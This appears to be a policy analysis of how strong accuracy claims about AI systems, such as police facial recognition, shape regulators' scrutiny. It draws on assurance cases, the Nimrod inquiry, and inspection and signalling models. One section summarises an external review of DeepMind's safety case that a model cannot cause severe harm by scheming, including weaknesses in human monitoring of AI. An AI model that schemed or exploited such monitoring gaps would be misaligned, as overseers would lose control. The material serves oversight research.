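A legislative committee that asks a police force whether its system works, and records the answer, is in a similar position to the participants who got no feedback. A regulator that would have to pay for a laboratory test is more like the participants who had to buy feedback. If oversight bodies react as the participants did, confident claims will most influence those that never see outcomes, and they will have no chance to discover the mistake.

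Regulators may react differently, however. Most of Sah and colleagues' participants were students, who had no legal duty to check anything, no expert staff, and no history with the adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this effect disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain. Careful inspectors may respond similarly, but their decision to inspect will also depend on their powers, budget and priorities.

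Vagueness can protect a speaker even after poor performance comes to light. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task. Some read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round, while others watched videos in which the candidates conveyed confidence through posture and tone of voice. About two thirds of each group first chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 40% of those who had read an explicit boast still chose the confident one, compared with 67% of those who had seen only confident body language. By analogy, a police force that promises a specific error rate and misses it may lose more trust than one that calls an equally poor system "world-leading".

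### How people respond to an AI system's stated confidence

Recent experiments show that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI system if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants judged whether an AI system's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone, then learned whether it was. Those who saw an overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. An official who reads one evaluation a year gets far less practice.

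People may not make full use of a stated accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answers. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answer together with its stated confidence increased people's confidence in their own answers.

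Confidence does not always persuade people, though. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI system's confident judgments that someone was being deceptive. A fraud investigator might similarly hesitate to accuse a claimant, whatever the vendor has promised. In all these studies, people decided whether to accept individual answers, which is closer to the work of a police officer or benefits official than to a regulator's evaluation of a whole system.

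### The candid bidder's disadvantage

Suppose two vendors offer a police force the same system at the same price, and it detects 88% of wanted people. One vendor says it will detect between 83% and 93% in street conditions, while the other says 99%. If the force awards marks for the highest stated accuracy and doesn't check the claims, the overconfident vendor wins. The force may never discover its mistake, since its records don't show whom the cameras missed.

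Competition can make the exaggeration worse. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found, in experiments where advisers sold advice to customers, that overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice and that competition made them more overconfident. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar confidence "arms race" among politicians. A vendor that would prefer to be candid may have to exaggerate because its rivals do.

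Publishing accuracy figures helps only if few bad products have good figures. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave 330 people a simulated market of ten AI systems to help with tasks such as assessing loan applications. Good systems gave correct answers 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, but a third of the bad systems had a high accuracy label. When three of the ten systems were bad, seven of the eight highly rated ones were good, and showing the labels helped participants get about one more answer in ten right. When nine of the ten were bad, only one of the four highly rated systems was good, and the labels produced no clear improvement.

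A buyer can reduce exaggeration by testing what it receives. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) analyse a market in which sellers of data state a price and a quality, and the buyer cannot see the quality beforehand. The buyer chooses the seller offering the lowest price per unit of information, sets the payment using the runner-up's offer, and voids the contract if the delivered data fail a lenient statistical test. Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a seller can do almost as well as possible by slightly understating its quality and adding a small mark-up, and that both distortions shrink as the purchase gets larger.

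A police force could copy the idea by making a contract depend on a trial with its own cameras and volunteers. Buying a complex AI system is harder than buying data, because the system's performance may change after the trial. Still, the model suggests that a check need not be severe to give vendors a reason to be candid, as long as a vendor that fails it loses the contract.

### Should calibration earn lighter scrutiny?

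Oversight bodies could also reward candour by inspecting a deployer less often if its past claims had proved about as reliable as it said they were. They could then spend more time on deployers with poor records.

However, building a useful record takes a long time. A vendor whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 75% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of capturing at least nine values out of ten. With 33 claims, an auditor who failed any vendor with seven or more misses would catch about three quarters of such vendors and wrongly fail about 4% of calibrated ones. Few police forces make 33 checkable claims about a system before its vendor replaces the software. Someone also has to check whether each claim was true, so the oversight body must scrutinise a deployer closely before it can justify scrutinising it less.

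Deployers could also game the record with easy claims. A police force might make nine claims it knows to be true, such as that the cameras will work on most days, and state each with 90% confidence. It might then claim with the same confidence that its system treats all ethnic groups equally. If that last claim is false, the force has still been right nine times out of ten, so it appears perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.09 is better than any deployer's in the earlier table. The oversight body can prevent this by choosing the questions itself and scoring the difficult ones separately.

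Even a record of well-calibrated claims on difficult questions doesn't show that a system is acceptable. A benefits agency might correctly predict, year after year, that 40% of its fraud alerts will be wrong. Its predictions would be well calibrated, but many innocent people would still face investigations or lose payments. Whether that is lawful or fair depends on what happens to those people, which an oversight body would still have to investigate.

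A deployer that receives lighter scrutiny because its claims are well calibrated could also become less calibrated as a result. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but such feedback is rare. Police officers, for example, become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience. A deployer that no longer had to measure its errors would lose this feedback.

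A poor record is therefore a stronger reason to increase scrutiny than a good record is a reason to reduce it. One clear failure of an absolute claim can justify a closer look immediately. A good record could reasonably spare a deployer some paperwork or routine visits, as long as someone independent kept measuring how often its system was wrong.

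## Assurance cases: how they expose or hide overclaiming

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can enter service, and AI companies have begun to write them too. Assurance cases are useful to oversight bodies because they must set out the steps from test results to claim, so a reader can look for the weak one. But a long, well-organised case can also make an unsupported claim look thoroughly checked.

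### The parts of a case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a case as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence. In full, building one involves seven steps:

1. State the top claim, a sentence about the system that is either true or false.
2. Give the context: the software version, the setting, the users and the period that the claim covers.
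3. Break the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check.
4. Write the argument, which explains why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true.
5. Attach evidence to each sub-claim, such as test results or records from operation.
6. Look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.
7. Record the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that nobody has resolved, and who has accepted the risk.

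Authors often draw the result as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

### One camera system, two top claims

Suppose a police force prepares a case for live facial recognition. The table shows an absolute case and a bounded case for the same system. All figures are illustrative.

| Part | Absolute case | Bounded case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system does not misidentify people. | The system raises a false alert for fewer than 1 in 5,000 passers-by, and detects at least 85% of people on the watchlist. |
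| Context | None | One software version and threshold, outdoor sites, up to 10,000 faces on the watchlist, valid for 12 months |
| Sub-claims | The algorithm does not match the wrong faces. Officers catch any mistakes. | Both rates held in a street trial. The trial resembled the planned use. |
| Argument | A mistake would have to get past both the algorithm and an officer. | If the trial was representative, its results apply to the planned use, with an allowance for chance. |
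| Evidence | A laboratory test on 3,000 people with no false matches, and officers' training records | 15 false alerts among 120,000 passers-by, and 180 of 200 volunteers detected |

One wrong match is enough to disprove the absolute claim, and the street trial produced 15. Each is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a claim is false. The force could reply that "misidentify" means a wrongful stop, so an alert that an officer dismisses doesn't count. But then the case depends on officers dismissing the wrong alerts, and training records show only that they attended a course.

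An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true. By the rule of three, a test on 3,000 people with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, or 100 false alerts on a day when 100,000 people pass the cameras. The argument also assumes that officers and the algorithm make different mistakes, which is doubtful when two people look alike. The force can't repair this case with more evidence, because no amount of testing could support its top claim.

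These objections barely weaken the bounded case, which already accounts for the false alerts and doesn't rely on officers. The trial produced one false alert per 8,000 passers-by and detected 90% of the volunteers. Allowing for chance, the force can be 95% confident that the false alert rate is below about 1 in 5,200, and equally confident that the detection rate is above about 86%, so the trial supports both parts of the claim.

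Other defeaters do affect it. Suppose a reviewer notices that every trial took place in daylight and asks for another after dark, in which the cameras detect only 28 of 40 volunteers (70%). That is well below the promised 85%, so the force has to either add "in daylight" to its claim or improve the cameras and test again.

The reviewer may also ask whether false alerts fall more heavily on one ethnic group. The force can look at the 15 people who set off false alerts, but it doesn't know the ethnicity of the 120,000 passers-by, so it cannot calculate a rate for each group. Finding out would take a separate test with many volunteers from each group. Until someone runs one, the force should record the question as a residual doubt, with the name of the official who accepted it.

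Even at the promised rate of 1 in 5,000, a crowd of 100,000 could produce about 20 false alerts. Someone has to decide whether that many is tolerable, and explain why, before the figures can justify a deployment.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before.

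The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000, and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for hazards, and writing the case became a box-ticking exercise.

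The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of failure-free operation, 30 years without a particular kind of accident gives only an even chance of another 30, and only if conditions stay the same. But the Nimrod's conditions had changed. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft were ageing and flying more intensively, and that nobody had treated the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as a warning.

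The document itself also showed signs of trouble. The manufacturer had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It had written the case without involving the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom knew that the case existed. Officials then signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. An overseer would have had grounds to refuse approval just from counting the unresolved risks, without any engineering analysis.

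Haddon-Cave found that audits of other military safety cases also tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. He noted that a witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had likewise complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

He nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The UK military still writes safety cases for its aircraft, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls.

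### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself was part of the problem. She summarised her main objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. In her view, someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and reviewers are prone to the same confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

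Leveson also doubted that regulators could evaluate whatever arguments applicants chose to submit. She pointed out that the UK had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Her objection applies fairly strongly to police AI, since the UK's biometrics commissioner has already asked whether the planned watchdog will have enough specialist staff.

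Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea oil platforms and helped to set up Australia's offshore regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias was a danger, and said that this was why British and Australian regulators challenged each case so rigorously. He disputed Leveson's statement, for which she had given no source, that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. Wilkinson had a professional stake in the system he was defending. Still, he and Leveson both think that a safety case is of little use without an expert and sceptical regulator, and they differ mainly on whether governments can be expected to provide one.

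Other replies to Leveson change how people write the case. In eliminative argumentation, the writer lists reasons why each claim might be false and then tries to rule them out. Confidence in the claim grows as evidence rules out these reasons, so supportive documents that rule out none of them add no confidence.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires every case to include a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Authors record each doubt and how they answered it, as engineers log hazards, and should stop only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The paper also recommends counter-cases, which are assurance cases for the opposite conclusion, such as "this system will lead to wrongful stops in ordinary use". Whoever writes a counter-case has a reason to look for evidence that the original authors missed.

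These methods depend on the vendor sincerely searching for objections. A vendor could fill its log with weak objections that it already knows how to answer, much as a deployer can improve its calibration record with easy predictions. This is harder when someone independent writes the counter-case. One of the 19 participants in the study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) said the best way to gain confidence in a case was an open discussion between its writers and several reviewers, although others had reservations about review.

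### Whether cases improve decisions

Researchers have little evidence on whether assurance cases expose or hide overclaiming. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, described the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor", even though they work in a university department that helped to develop the method. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Sujan et al. (2016) also reported a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

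Some evidence favours safety cases. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. However, the review covered perceived benefits, and companies that have spent heavily on a safety case may be inclined to think it worthwhile.

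Accident statistics don't settle whether safety cases make systems safer, because major accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare the results with and without a safety case. Leveson observed that civil aviation has an excellent safety record without using safety cases, but she acknowledged that industries differ in many other ways.

Smaller experiments would be more practical. In the same mailing-list discussion, Andrew Rae, then a safety researcher at the University of York, proposed studying whether reviewers perform differently when primed to believe that a system is probably safe. A similar experiment could test whether an absolute claim weakens scrutiny. Researchers could plant the same errors in two copies of a facial recognition assurance case, one headed "the system does not misidentify people" and the other headed with a bounded claim. They could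 then give each copy to a different group of inspectors and count the errors each group finds.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Publishing a safety case lets outsiders examine its argument. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it released in 2025, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0.

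Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, but some had never worked on a safety case. They relied mainly on public documents. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

DeepMind's argument had a simple structure:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
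- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, independently worked out ways severe harm might arise, searched for defeaters and weighed the evidence.

The reviewers first struggled to work out what the top claim meant. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. These gaps make the claim hard to assess, which is also the problem with a bare accuracy figure.

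DeepMind supported its first premise partly by arguing that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage.

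The second premise depended on DeepMind's tests of the model. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked them in deployment. A police force makes a similar leap when it cites a laboratory test of facial recognition as evidence of how the system performs on a busy street.

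The team also wrote three counter-cases:

- The tests cannot justify a claim of inability. They were narrow and partly overlapping, and DeepMind had not shown that they measured everything the model could do.
- The case relies on human oversight without describing it in enough detail. People who monitor an AI system may trust it too readily, become tired of alerts, or have more output to check than they can manage.
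- Testing the product is not enough when a failure could be severe. The developer should also show that its organisation and working methods are sound, as aviation and nuclear companies have to do.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers find out what decision a case supports, what system and setting it covers, and how long it remains valid. Reviewers should also ask which parts the developer considers weakest, ideally after forming their own opinion. If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show the evidence to trusted reviewers.

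The review doesn't establish that Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods. Bloomfield helped to create it, and no second team reviewed the same case with another method. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Still, a strong claim attracted scrutiny here because DeepMind had published the reasoning behind it. The reviewers recognised that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing such cases.

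### Reviewing cases with AI

A review like this took about four person-months. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). To test whether language models could help, the researchers had four models review four assurance cases against four criteria. They used three prompt styles and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

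Some comments were specific and useful, such as one from DeepSeek-R1 that identified a lack of evidence for the claim that "overinfusion" is mitigated in the case for a pain-relief pump. But all four models sometimes invented parts of a case or missed errors such as duplicate labels. Their scores for the same case also agreed about as often as expected by chance, with results from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This measure counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, so it somewhat overstates the models' inconsistency.

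The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. A more lasting problem is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws in each case, so they could not calculate how many the models had missed. Instead, one of the researchers rated all the reviews for usefulness.

Language models can also suggest defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes automated quality checks on 171 AI-generated defeaters from two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. An inspector could use such a list to raise questions that a vendor had not considered, but might have to sort through many trivial ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing defeaters.

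### Measuring whether evidence supports a claim

A reviewer can test how well evidence supports a claim by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a police force claims a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, and has run 3,000 independent searches without a false match. A system that only just met the claim would produce this result 74% of the time. One with a false match rate of 1 in 500 would produce it only 0.25% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the system is not that bad. But a system with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would still produce it 55% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes a system that meets the claim from one with twice the claimed rate.

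Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to DeepMind's tests. They stated their conclusions in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two team members who did the work found that the approach made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they could not use the results directly.

A cruder mistake is to assume that a record proves something merely because it exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested for this with 64 artificial cases about decisions made by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In each case, a checker had to decide whether the records were good enough to answer questions such as who took an action and on whose authority. Checkers that looked only for an activity log, or only for records in the right format, overstated the evidence in 75% of cases.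 Solozobov's own method, which assesses each question separately, never overstated it but was only 56% accurate. Avoiding overstatement is not enough to make a checker useful, since one that always answered "insufficient" would avoid it too.

### When a thick document replaces testing

A figure such as "97% accurate" gives a reviewer almost nothing to examine. A good assurance case sets out which people the test covered, what must be true for the results to apply elsewhere, which doubts were considered, and who accepted those that remain. The reviewer can then spend a limited testing budget on the most informative tests. For the bounded facial recognition case, this would mean testing after dark or comparing ethnic groups, since another daylight trial would add little.

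However, a body that only reads a case has not tested anything itself, and a long document can discourage it from going further. Haddon-Cave complained that authors padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and warned that complicated diagrams offer false comfort. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who must search hundreds of pages may check the presentation instead of the argument. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safer.

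An inspector can check for this fairly quickly by choosing one important claim and following it down to the evidence. If the evidence is a set of measurements, with a date, a software version and a number of cases, the inspector can examine them or have someone repeat them. If it is a policy, a training record or another report, someone has probably substituted paperwork for a test. It also helps to request earlier drafts. Authors who search seriously for defeaters usually have to narrow a claim or run another test at some point, so an absolute claim that is the same in every draft suggests that nobody searched very hard.

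## The argument that strong claims reduce scrutiny, and the objections

An inspector can trace a claim down to its evidence only after deciding that the system deserves a look. A strong claim might discourage that decision. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight bodies cannot test every system.
2. They test the systems that they think carry the most risk.
3. A deployer's claim of strong performance lowers the risk they perceive.
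4. They believe the claim before anyone has checked it.
5. Therefore, strong claims lead oversight bodies to test less.

Strong claims can reduce scrutiny even when everyone involved is honest and diligent. The deployer may sincerely believe its claim, and the oversight body may be trying to spend a small budget well. But each premise of this argument is open to challenge.

### Objections to the premises

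A limited budget matters less when one test serves many users. Every police force that searches the Police National Database uses the same algorithm, so a single laboratory test covers them all. The law can also make vendors or deployers pay for a test, as car owners pay for roadworthiness checks. If every system has to pass a test, the oversight body doesn't choose which systems to test, so a claim can't influence that choice. These approaches work well for laboratory tests, but less well for measuring errors in operation, which someone has to do separately in each place.

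Oversight bodies may also have reasons not to test even the riskiest systems. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users, AI developers and regulators who copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Regulators receive funding when people use AI, whether or not they check it. Checking costs them c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. If a share x of users trust AI and a share y of developers follow the rules, a regulator that checks is worse off than one that doesn't by:

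c + x(1 − y)v

This is always positive, so regulators do best by never checking, and strong claims cannot reduce testing that doesn't happen. Regulators may have a reason to check if the government pays them a reward b for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose that everyone uses AI, one developer in five is unsafe and a check costs 5. Checking is then worthwhile if b − v is more than 25. If only one developer in twenty is unsafe, b − v has to exceed 100, so the incentive to check weakens as developers improve. The model fits a private audit firm better than a public inspectorate with a legal duty to inspect, but public bodies also have budgets to protect.

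Even a diligent auditor may have good reasons not to concentrate on the greatest risk. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), Lin, Ding and colleagues modelled audits of companies that must remove personal data from trained AI models. In their model, the company removes data less thoroughly as deletion requests increase. This makes violations easier to detect, so the auditor can inspect less.

The premise that strong claims lower perceived risk is doubtful for experienced inspectors. If every vendor calls its product highly accurate, inspectors learn nothing new when another vendor does. The best evidence for the premise is an experiment by Sah and colleagues, in which people were less willing to pay to check a confident adviser, but most participants were students, not inspectors.

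Finally, the law can require evidence before a claim is accepted, as consumer protection law does for some advertising. For US federal courts, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) contains guidance that the side offering a machine's output must show that the machine's method is probably reliable. Under this guidance, if nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find that the side has not shown its reliability. However, a formal requirement may not change what judges do in practice. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, on a draft rule for machine-generated evidence, reported litigators' warnings that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

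### An inspection model

A simple model shows when it makes sense to test less after hearing a claim. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 deployers with one system each, and 20 of the systems are faulty. A test costs 5 and always finds a fault if there is one. An undetected fault costs 100.

Testing a system costs 5 and saves 100p on average, where p is the probability that the system is faulty, so testing is worthwhile when p is above 5%. Without further information p is 20%, so each test saves 20 on average and the regulator should test every system.

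Now suppose that some deployers claim that their systems do not make mistakes. The regulator believes that 90% of deployers with sound systems would say this, but only 10% of those with faulty ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a fault after hearing the claim is:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

A test would now save only 2.7 on average, so the regulator stops testing deployers that make the claim. It still tests the others, whose systems it believes are 69% likely to be faulty. The table shows the results both if the regulator is right about who makes the claim and if deployers with faulty systems actually make it as often as those with sound ones.

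| | Regulator is right | Faulty deployers claim just as often |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers making the claim | 74, including 2 with faulty systems | 90, including 18 with faulty systems |
| True chance of a fault after the claim | 2.7% | 20% |
| Cost of testing the others | 130 | 50 |
| Cost of undetected faults | 200 | 1,800 |
| Total cost | 330 | 1,850 |
| Total cost of testing everyone | 500 | 500 |

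Trusting the claim saves 170 if the claim is true and loses 1,350 if it's false. With these figures, skipping the test makes sense only if fewer than about 19% of deployers with faulty systems make the claim. A regulator would need good evidence to be confident of that, since those deployers have the most to gain from avoiding a test.

The regulator could discover its mistake fairly cheaply. It expected 26 deployers to make no claim and 18 of those to have faulty systems, but only ten make no claim, and just two of those have faulty systems. It could also test ten of the 90 deployers that made the claim, which would cost 50 and have about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty system, compared with about 25% if its original beliefs were correct.

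The model also assumes that the regulator cares about all the harm a fault causes. In practice, most of that harm may fall on the people whom a system wrongly flags. If the regulator counts only 20 of the 100, a test is worth 4 to it on average, so it will test nothing even before it hears a claim.

### When a claim carries information

Once deployers know they can avoid a test by making a claim, those with faulty systems have a strong reason to make it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a police force that wants its cameras to work will readily tell an engineer where they fail. But an inspector learns much less from a speaker who wants to avoid inspection.

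A costly signal is more informative because it costs more to send if the claim is false. Suppose a deployer with a faulty system gains 10 by avoiding a test, but pays a fine of 90 if the regulator catches it making a false claim. If the regulator tests a share q of the deployers that make the claim, a false claim is worth 10(1 − q) − 90q on average. This is negative when q is above 10%, so testing slightly more than one in ten would deter false claims.

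Successful deterrence makes the tests look pointless. If only deployers with sound systems make the claim, the regulator's tests find nothing, and it will be tempted to stop testing, which would let false claims return. The regulator can avoid this by committing in advance to a rate of inspection. Lin and colleagues prove that in their model an auditor gets better value by disclosing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping it secret.

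Fines also work badly with claims of no error. Even a good facial recognition system sometimes makes mistakes, so a strictly enforced fine would deter vendors of good systems from making the claim too. A claim can distinguish good systems from bad ones only if it sets a standard that good systems usually meet, such as detecting at least 85% of listed people.

Warranties are the classic example of a costly signal. Michael Spence explained in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) that buyers can infer reliability from a guarantee because it costs less to offer on a product that seldom fails. Suppose a good camera system has a 5% chance of missing its promised detection rate in a trial, a poor system has a 60% chance, and offering a guarantee would bring either vendor £200,000 in extra profit before any refund. A £1 million refund would cost the good system's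 vendor £50,000 on average and the poor system's vendor £600,000, so only the good system's vendor should offer the guarantee. A £100,000 refund would cost them £5,000 and £60,000 on average, so both would offer it and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

Sanford Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that if warranties are easy to offer and enforce, buyers will assume that a seller without one has the worst product. Any seller with a better product then has a reason to offer a warranty, until only sellers of the worst products go without. An oversight body could apply this reasoning to a vendor that advertises 97% accuracy but refuses to put the figure in a contract.

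Both accounts depend on someone being able to tell when a product has failed. If the chance that anyone will run the trial is only one in ten, the £1 million refund costs the vendors £5,000 and £60,000 on average, the same as the smaller refund did. A guarantee therefore cannot replace measurement. It also covers only the errors listed in it, so the terms of New York's contract for the gunshot detector ShotSpotter matter.

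A regulator could use the same incentives. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI providers pay a fee to enter a market, then choose a licence that caps their prices according to their test results. The regulator sets the terms so that only providers that follow the rules can expect to recover the fee. This gives rule-breakers a reason to stay out of the market, even though any single test might give the wrong result.

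Singh and colleagues prove that this works perfectly only for rules where a random mixture of two systems that break the rule must also break it. Suppose a rule demands at least 80% accuracy for both men and women. One system is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, and another is the reverse. Each breaks the rule, but a provider that picks between them at random for each case is 82.5% accurate for both groups, so it complies. Expected income is an average, so if neither system can recover the fee on its own, the mixture can't either. The regulator therefore has to either exclude a provider that complies or admit one that doesn't. Rules about fair treatment of different groups often have this problem, so financial incentives may be hardest to use for claims of no bias.

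### The view that strong claims attract scrutiny

A rival view holds that absolute claims lead to more scrutiny. One confirmed mistake is enough to refute a claim that a system makes no errors. Such a claim may also create liability, since people harmed by the system can hold the deployer to it. A journalist, campaigner or defence lawyer who finds a mistake also has a better story if the deployer said that mistakes never happen.

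This view is compatible with the inspection model, because a claim can make an oversight body more confident in a system and still lead it to test more. Suppose an absolute claim lowers the perceived chance of a fault to 2.7% but also reduces the cost of a useful test from 5 to 1, because the regulator needs only one counterexample. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%, so the regulator should test after all.

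Two earlier examples give the rival view some support. Outside reviewers spent three months examining Google DeepMind's strong claim that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also questioned the Home Office about the settings behind its claim of no significant bias. But neither the reviewers nor the committee tested a system, so these examples are evidence of close reading more than of testing.

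A counterexample can refute an absolute claim only if someone notices it and can prove it. When a camera misses a wanted person, nobody knows. Someone wrongly accused of fraud knows the system made a mistake but may be unable to prove it. Liability can also reduce scrutiny, because a deployer that expects to be sued has a reason to withhold records and contest every case.

### Telling the two views apart

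The two views predict different behaviour by oversight bodies:

| Observation | If strong claims reduce scrutiny | If strong claims increase it |
|---|---|---|
| When the body starts testing | After harm becomes public | Soon after the claim, before any known harm |
| Similar systems with more modest claims | The body tests them more | The body tests them less |
| Reasons in the body's records | It cites the claim as a reason not to test | It cites the claim as a reason to test |
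| The deployer withdraws or weakens its claim | Testing increases | Testing decreases |

A deployer may make a strong claim because its system is already controversial, so comparisons between systems can mislead. Such a system might be tested more than others even if the claim itself reduced testing. Comparisons should also record who did the testing, because strong claims could attract journalists and academics while reassuring regulators. Both views would then be partly right.

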